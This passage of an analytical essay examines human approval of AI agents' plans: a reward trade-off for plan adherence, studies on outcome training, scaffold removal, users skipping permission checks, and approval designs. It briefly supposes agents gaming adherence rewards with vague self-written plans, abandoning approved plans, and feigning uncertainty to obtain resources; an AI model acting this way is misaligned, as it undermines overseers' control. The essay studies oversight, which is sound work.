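A λ of 0.3 is enough to keep the strong executor to the plan, but a λ of 0.1 is not. The weak executor has no incentive to abandon the plan even when λ is zero.

Executors can also depart from a plan at a single step. Suppose the strong executor has completed three steps of a four-step plan and finds that the assumption behind the fourth is false. Continuing would certainly fail, while a repair would succeed with probability 0.8, so ΔS is 0.8. If adherence is the share of steps kept, the repair lowers adherence by 0.25, and λ would have to exceed 3.2 to prevent it. If a run counts as adherent only when it keeps every step, λ would have to exceed 0.8. The λ of 0.3 that stops the executor from abandoning the plan is therefore too low to prevent the repair under either definition. Many approvers would welcome the repair, but not if the fourth step was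 a safety check.

λ can also be too high. When it is above 1, a run that follows the whole plan and fails gets more reward than a run that ignores the plan and succeeds, so training would push the agent to follow a failing plan even when dropping it would guarantee success.

A fixed λ can also stop working when the tasks or the models change. With ten steps instead of four, the strong executor succeeds 43 points more often without the plan, and a λ of 0.3 no longer keeps it on the plan. A fixed λ would also stop working if the adherence cost grew as models improved, but it is unclear from the evidence whether that cost grows. If it does not, a fixed λ still deters executors from abandoning plans outright. In the variant of the example where a better model also writes better plans, the gap in success rates is about 1 point and a λ of 0.02 is enough.

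The incentive to make single-step repairs can grow even then. When a run must keep every step, the λ needed to prevent the last repair equals the executor's chance of making it, which is 0.2 for the weak executor and 0.8 for the strong one. Developers can raise λ for each new model if they measure how often it departs from the plan.

An executor that writes its own plans can earn the reward for following them without giving up any freedom. A plan such as "find the fault and fix it" is almost impossible to violate, so this reward favours vague plans unless the approver rejects them. Software can prevent the executor from departing from the plan, but training can still reward whatever it manages to do within a broadly defined step. MONA changes the reward so that each step is judged by the supervisor's approval rather than its later results.

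### Does training on results weaken plan following?

A direct test would measure how closely a model follows plans written by someone else, before and after training it on results alone. Four recent studies address related questions, but none includes this test.

The closest study is *Beyond Accuracy*, by Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on 40,000 problems. A correct answer earned 2 points in the required format and 1 point otherwise, and a wrong answer lost 1 point. They then trained it on 5,700 harder problems, with parts of the solutions as hints. The researchers tested the models with and without plans, which GPT-4.1 had extracted from known solutions and graduate students had checked.

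One problem asks for the whole number n whose fifth power equals 133⁵ + 110⁵ + 84⁵ + 27⁵. The plan has six steps, which include finding the remainders when n is divided by small primes, combining them into a remainder for 30, and testing the candidates that are left. Wang and colleagues found that models without a plan sometimes write a program instead, which can be more reliable. They also found that following a supplied plan made models more likely to miss special cases.

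The untrained model did worse with a plan on four of the five benchmarks. The trained models did about as well with a plan as without one, or slightly better, except on AIME24, a set of hard competition problems. There the twice-trained model scored 50.4% without a plan and 47.9% with one, a difference of six attempts out of 240 (eight at each of 30 problems).

The trained models' accuracy held up better when they were given plans, which seems to contradict the idea that outcome training makes plans hurt performance more. But the study didn't measure whether the models followed their plans, and a model that ignored its plan would also score the same with and without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to form and follow their own strategies more than to carry out other people's.

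Relevant facts and theorems raised the trained models' accuracy by just over 4 points on average but lowered the untrained model's by 5.4 points. The trained models were much weaker at working through a fixed breakdown of the problem. The twice-trained model solved 50.4% of the AIME24 problems but answered every subquestion correctly for only 17.5% of them. Part of that gap arises because one wrong answer to a subquestion counts as a failure. Still, the gap suggests that a model can often reach the right answer without being able to complete each step a person would lay out.

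*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes down. During training on results, this dependence fell in 19 of 40 tasks, and in 18 it ended close to zero. In 17 tasks the reasoning also became less useful to a verifier working out how the model reached its answer. The other tasks showed no such decline, and the reasoning tended to stay important where it had been important at the start. Training on results can therefore weaken the link between written steps and answers, though the model wrote these steps itself and nobody had approved them.

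*ReasonIF* (2025) tests whether reasoning models follow ordinary instructions, rather than plans, about how to reason, such as which language to use or how long the reasoning should be. At best, fewer than 25% of the reasoning texts complied, and compliance was worse on harder tasks. The study tested only models that were already trained, so it can't show whether outcome rewards caused the low compliance.

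*Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) added a reward for following the user's constraints. On some training tasks, the reward was the share of those constraints that the model met, and on mathematics and science questions it was 1 for a correct answer. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, rose from 61.7 to 71.7. Its average on six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0, but it lost 1.3 and 2.7 points on two sets of competition mathematics.

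The constraints, such as using a particular data format or imitating an author's style, rarely conflict with solving the problem. ΔS in the inequality was therefore probably close to zero, so even a small reward for obedience was enough. An approved plan that rules out a better approach would be a harder case.

### What engineers remove when a better model arrives

Developers who test an agent with each new model can see which parts of the scaffold still help. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve.

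In a post from March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic describes a scaffold for building whole applications. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator then built the application in "sprints", one feature at a time. Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and an evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. This proposal was close to an approved plan, with a model as the approver. The evaluator then clicked through the running application and could fail the sprint.

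With Claude Opus 4.5, the engineer compared this scaffold with a single agent on a request for a program that makes video games. The scaffold cost over 20 times as much, but its game worked, while the single agent's game didn't respond to the player. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints and the agreement before each one. Without them, the new model worked coherently for over two hours and built a music-production program.

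The engineer kept the planner, because without it the generator built applications with fewer features. The engineer also kept the evaluator, but had it inspect the work once at the end instead of once per sprint. An earlier attempt to remove many parts at once had hurt performance, so the engineer went back to removing one at a time.

Outcome pressure removed the detailed steps that the evaluator had approved but left the broad plan in place. The evidence is one engineer's judgement of a few applications, and the model changed along with the scaffold. It shows how such a decision happens but doesn't measure the performance cost of adherence.

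Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (April 2026) describes a plan that became a burden as models improved. Claude Code originally had a to-do list to keep the model on track, and the program reminded the model of its goal every five turns. More capable models treated the list as binding and failed to change it when they needed a different course. Anthropic replaced it with a list of tasks that the model can alter or delete. This probably improves results, though the post gives no figures. However, the new list cannot hold the model to a plan, because the model can rewrite it at will.

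Simon Willison, a software developer, notes that Claude Code's built-in instructions recently shrank by 80%, and that long lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of the newest models' work. Such lists restrict an agent similarly to an approved plan.

Developers also drop planning structure for reasons unrelated to capability. Daniel Vaughan's *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026) reports that Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped offering its plan-tracking tool by default on 31 August 2026. The model used the tool to list steps and mark each one as done. The tool clashed with outside planning systems such as Jira, because the model sometimes updated one list and sometimes the other. In unattended automated runs, it also used up text and tool calls for no benefit. Users can still approve a plan at the start and can switch the tool back on. Without it, they lose the running record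 of which approved steps the agent has finished, so departures from the plan become harder to notice.

Some products have added more planning. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) released an early preview of Ultraplan, which lets users draft a plan online, then review and comment on it before work starts.

### What users approve and what they skip

Users also add pressure when checking takes time. The Decoder reports that, in an Anthropic study, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. This may be because people learn to trust the agent, or because those who dislike interruptions use it more.

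Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans that Claude presents. One in four interactive sessions starts in a mode that skips permission requests entirely. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several subscription plans so that an automatic classifier, instead of the user, checks each action.

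Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where people may take less care than with their own code. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer unattended runs.

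Approval of single actions is therefore vulnerable to outcome pressure, since it interrupts the work and caught little in this test. Approval of plans may be less vulnerable because it happens less often and users evidently engage with it. But a 39% rejection rate doesn't prove that users reject the right plans. Participants in He and colleagues' study trusted flawed plans as often as good ones.

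Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted automatic checking submit about 25% more code changes. They chose to adopt it, so they may have been more productive anyway, and more changes are not necessarily better ones. A company choosing between products would still notice the figure, and it is unlikely to have a similar one for the mistakes an approver would have caught.

### Do systems built on approved steps last?

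Ought, a research organisation that developed the AI research assistant Elicit, set out the general argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). A process-based system works through a task in steps that people can understand, and each step is supervised. To answer a question about iron supplements, for example, it would clarify the question, search for studies, discard the unsuitable or badly designed ones and summarise the rest. Developers of an outcome-based system adjust all its parts together to improve the final result.

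Ought describes both designs as *attractors*, meaning that developers find it hard to move away from either once it is established, but considers outcome-based systems much harder to leave. Developers can divide a task into meaningful parts, then adjust every part to raise one overall score. This almost always improves the score, but the parts no longer do what their names suggest, so nobody can inspect them separately.

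This is the reward inequality with λ set to zero. It can happen in stages. For example, a developer might keep separate models for searching, extracting and summarising, and train only the search model on users' ratings of the final answer.

The argument has some historical support, since computer vision and language processing began with structured systems and end-to-end training produced much better ones. Ought also notes that leading laboratories had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps.

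Ought's argument that process-based systems could also last relies on self-regulation. One part of the system proposes a change that would raise the overall score, and another part rejects it because a component would lose its clear role. Ought concedes that this works only within a single system, and only if there is a fairly sharp line between components with a clear role and those without one.

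Ivan Vendrov, commenting on Ought's post, asks why anyone would build in such a rule when the people running the system face strong pressure to improve the final result. Following the rule lowers performance, and the people who bear that loss can delete the rule. He suggests that structured systems could win anyway because their parts are reusable. A robot arm could combine a general vision model with a general movement model, and many other products could share the cost of training both. Systems would then stay divided into parts for as long as training the models costs more than running them. But they would be divided into parts that are cheap to share, which may not be the steps an approver can judge.

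A reply to Vendrov points out that a system trained only on a final score may behave badly in situations unlike its training. This gives operators a reason to keep some structure even if they care only about their own product. The reason is weaker in practice because operators see the higher score before release and the failures after it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asks how large the alignment tax would be under a strict scheme that Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has discussed. In this scheme, which works like MONA, the only training signal is a supervisor's judgement of proposed steps.

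Byrnes expects the performance cost to be very high for advanced systems, perhaps so high that they could achieve nothing significant. For example, an AI designing an aeroplane might propose asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This could be an excellent idea, but a supervisor who has not followed the project cannot tell it from the many similar questions that would lead nowhere. To judge it, the supervisor would have to redo much of the work. Steps that gather information are especially hard to judge because their value depends on what the AI doesn't know, and the supervisor can't verify that. An AI might ask to buy a $225 safety standard, claiming to be unsure about something it already knows.

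Byrnes's argument is strongest when the supervisor knows much less than the agent, which is also when control is least valuable in Aghion and Tirole's model. But he has in mind a future kind of AI that learns mainly by planning and trial and error, and he warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. He also allows that the performance cost might be zero or negative for current systems. An approved plan is less restrictive than the scheme he criticises, because the approver judges the whole plan once and can leave room for the agent to gather information within a step.

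The inequality also implies that outcome pressure favors keeping any plan that raises success, because ΔS is then negative and leaving the plan lowers the reward. A company that wanted only good results would therefore keep human-curated skills and Oota and colleagues' hierarchical executor, which usually raised success. Ought similarly argues that the pressure to train end to end weakens as people get better at building process-based systems.

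A company has a performance reason to keep a plan only while the plan improves results, and that reason doesn't extend to having a person approve it. If waiting for approval slows the work and rarely changes the result, the company can keep the plan and drop the approval step. Anthropic's engineer kept the planner because it improved the applications, but no person had to approve its specifications before the generator started building.

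## Can the cost be cut while approval is kept?

If approval slows agents down or makes them fail more tasks, a company can remove the approver or change what the approver decides. Letting the agent replan without approval allows it to complete some tasks it would otherwise fail, but nobody has approved the new steps. Writing every branch in advance lets the approver review every possible step, but it makes the plan long and hard to check. The table shows four designs between these extremes.

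| Design | What the executor gains | What the approver gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser steps | Choice of how to do each step | Control over the details |
| Breaking a step down when it fails | A second, more detailed attempt | Review of the smaller steps, unless the program sends them back |
| New approval for each change of plan | A way to change course after a surprise | Time during the run |
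| Approval for risky actions only | Free choice among the other actions | Control over the order of work |

### Coarser steps

*Magentic-UI* (2025), by Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, describes a research prototype from Microsoft that uses short plans. The planner writes a list of steps in plain language, which the user can edit and must accept before work starts. In a two-step plan for collecting the latest papers on computer use, a web-browsing agent finds the papers, then a coding agent writes their details to a file. The median plan had two steps on three of the four benchmarks, far fewer than in Foerster and colleagues' computer-use plans.

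A two-step plan is quick to read, but it leaves the search terms, the number of papers and the choice of websites to the executor. A step such as "find the ticket prices" allows the agent to use any website. In a trial with 12 users, one noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium ticket prices somewhere other than the aquarium's own website, and let it continue.

The claim that coarser steps improve success rests more on argument than on measurement. Del Rosario and colleagues describe designs with coarser steps but do not test them, and Mozannar and colleagues did not compare short plans with detailed ones. The closest evidence comes from Oota and colleagues, whose executors repaired many bugs during the early steps of their plans.

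### Breaking a step down only when it fails

An approver rarely knows in advance which steps will be hard. *ADaPT* (2023), by Prasad, Koller and colleagues, describes a program that adds detail only where the executor needs it. The executor first tries the whole task, such as putting a clean mug on a desk. If it reports failure, a planner splits the task into three to five subtasks, and the program handles each one the same way, down to a fixed depth. Subtasks can be steps that must all succeed in order, or alternatives, as when "find a mug" becomes "look on the countertop, or look in the cabinet".

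The researchers tested it with GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop), and TextCraft (a text game about crafting Minecraft items). The table gives success rates.

| Benchmark | ReAct loop | Fixed plan | ADaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 43.3% | 43.3% | 71.6% |
| WebShop | 32.0% | 17.0% | 44.0% |
| TextCraft | 19.0% | 27.0% | 52.0% |

The fixed plan had an adherence cost of 15 points on WebShop, whereas ADaPT produced a gain of 12 points. Extra attempts do not explain the result, because retrying the ReAct loop used a similar number of model calls and reached only 47.8%, 30.0% and 15.0%. However, the fixed plans were more detailed than ADaPT's, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of breaking steps down late from the benefit of coarser steps.

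Harder tasks also got more detailed breakdowns. Successful runs on TextCraft used an average of 1.9 levels of breakdown for recipes with two levels and 2.8 for recipes with three. If an approver reviewed each breakdown, the easy tasks would need little attention.

This experiment had no approval step, and the executor began without a plan. To keep approval, a program would have to start from an approved plan and break down only the steps that fail. The approver could treat the smaller steps as part of the step they had accepted, or ask to see them. In either case, the program may be unable to undo what a failed attempt changed.

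The design also relies on the executor to recognise its own failures. The executor's reports closely matched the true results on these benchmarks, but Prasad and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on whether language models can judge their own work in general.

### A new approval for each change of plan

In the four-step example with invented numbers, each step's assumption holds with probability 0.9, and a rigid plan succeeds 65.6% of the time. Suppose the executor stops at every false assumption and sends it to the approver, and the two of them repair the plan with probability 0.8. Then:

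success = (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8)⁴ = 0.98⁴ = 92.2%

reviews per task = 0.1 × (1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + 0.98³) ≈ 0.39

The sum in brackets is the average number of steps the executor reaches, since the task ends when a repair fails. About a third of tasks need at least one review. The review count excludes approval of the original plan, which adds one decision per task unless many tasks share a plan. The strong executor succeeded 87.6% of the time under free execution, so its adherence cost changes from +22.0 points to −4.6, meaning it now succeeds more often than under free execution. With ten steps, reviews raise success from 34.9% to 81.7%, at about 0.91 reviews per task.

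The calculation assumes that the executor notices every false assumption. If it notices only half, success falls to 78.1% and the number of reviews falls to 0.18. A low number of reviews can therefore mean that the executor is missing problems.

Magentic-UI may show this pattern. After each action, a model checks whether the plan still works, and if it does not, the system takes a new plan to the user. Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 GAIA questions with other language models playing the user:

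| Condition | Correct answers | Tasks in which the system asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| No user, plans accepted automatically | 30.3% | none |
| Simulated user running a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Simulated user with notes on how to solve the task | 51.9% | 10% |

The system failed about 70% of the tasks on its own but rarely asked for help. Its instructions were to ask only after other attempts had failed, and nothing in a GAIA task shows that an approach has gone wrong. On WebGames, a set of browser puzzles that show a password on success, the system made a new plan in 52.9% of tasks, roughly as often as it failed.

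The gain of up to 21.6 points is real but does not isolate the effect of approval. The simulated user also improved the plans, and it answered the question itself when the system had no answer (18% of tasks in the best condition). In 6% of the tasks that the system answered itself, the simulated user had accidentally revealed the solution. The baseline also had a plan, so the gain is not measured against free execution. Mozannar and colleagues argue that this help takes a fraction of the effort people would need to do the tasks themselves, but no people took part in the test.

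### Approval for risky actions only

An approver can also set limits and review only the riskiest actions. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, tested such limits on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The executor chose its own steps, but software checked every tool call against rules about which resources and kinds of action the task called for and which combinations of actions were forbidden within a session. An action that was hard to reverse, had wide effects or involved sensitive data could also require approval specific to that action.

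The strict version refused every action that required approval. In the interactive version, the test program supplied approval whenever an action lacked only that. The executor therefore never asked a person for anything or requested wider limits, and Muruaga does not report how many approvals the program supplied. The table shows how often the agent completed the user's task in runs that each included a hostile instruction hidden in the data.

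| Tasks | Runs | No limits | Strict | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 560 | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 144 | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 140 | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 105 | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| All, weighted by runs | 949 | 84.1% | 70.2% | 75.5% |

The strict limits lowered success by 13.9 points and the interactive limits by 8.6, so simulated approval recovered 5.3 points. An approver who agreed to every request immediately would recover the same amount, but a real approver would refuse some requests and delay others. The remaining 8.6 points come from rules that approval could not lift, such as forbidden combinations of actions. An approver who could lift those rules might recover more success but would have more requests to read.

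Muruaga also corrected faulty rules for these four sets of tasks before the final runs, so the loss could be larger in a new field. Approving limits also differs from approving a plan, because the approver learns what the agent cannot do but not what it will do.

Requesting approval only for risky actions can reduce performance much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey, highlights RTBAS, a system that adjusts its requests to the estimated risk and has a reported utility loss of 2%. The tasks and rules differ from Muruaga's, so the two figures can't be used to rank the systems.

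Users disagree about which actions are risky. Half of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI found it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two preferred more approvals than strictly necessary. Three thought it excessive to approve a new plan that they had just requested. A program could skip approval of a plan the user has just requested without taking any control away from the user.

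### How much time do people spend?

*Cocoa*, which Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built for scientists, comes closest to measuring the time people spend. It places an agent inside a document editor, where the agent proposes a plan. The researcher can edit, take over or rerun any step, or correct its output. After a large edit, the agent rewrites the later steps.

Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent, for about 25 minutes each, on questions from their own projects. The table gives the share of the session they spent on each activity.

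| Activity | Cocoa | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the agent's output | 33.6% | 54.1% |
| Planning or requesting work | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| Correcting output or doing steps themselves | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| Total | 70.3% | 74.6% |

Total time barely differed, so the editable plan changed how people spent their time more than it reduced it. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps and took over or handed back 15. They rated Cocoa easier to steer than chat (median 4 out of 5 against 3), but their ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. Feng and colleagues did not measure whether the work was better or faster, and neither condition had the agent work alone.

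Seven of the participants then used Cocoa in their own work for a week. They kept more steps for themselves than they had in the lab, especially close reading and decisions about strategy. They may therefore spend more time with the system as they learn what the agent does badly.

### When reviews are slow, careless or many

If each review in the four-step example takes two hours, the average delay is about 47 minutes per task, but only the third of tasks that need a review are delayed. If half of the reviews come too late to save the task, success drops to 78.1% and the adherence cost for the strong executor is +9.5 points. To match free execution, the approver and executor must repair about 68% of the false assumptions in time.

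Some Cocoa users avoided waiting by letting the agent continue while they checked earlier steps. This works for a literature search, where a person can rerun a step. Others paused after every step because they didn't want to waste computation on work built on a mistake.

An organisation that runs 1,000 such tasks a day would receive about 390 reviews, which would take more than 32 hours at five minutes each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. These measures protect the quality of review but take more time or money, and the recommendation is based on argument rather than test results.

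In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often careless approval does harm.

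In the four-step example, the success rate is 92.2% when the approver accepts every proposed repair without reading it, the same as replanning without approval. It is 88.4% when the approver wrongly refuses 13% of the good repairs. A company that judges approvers only by success rate would therefore prefer the careless one.

Detecting whether approvals have become a formality requires a separate measurement. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers harmless but incorrect proposals, which the software blocks before they take effect, and counting how many they catch. It also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. If approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy states.
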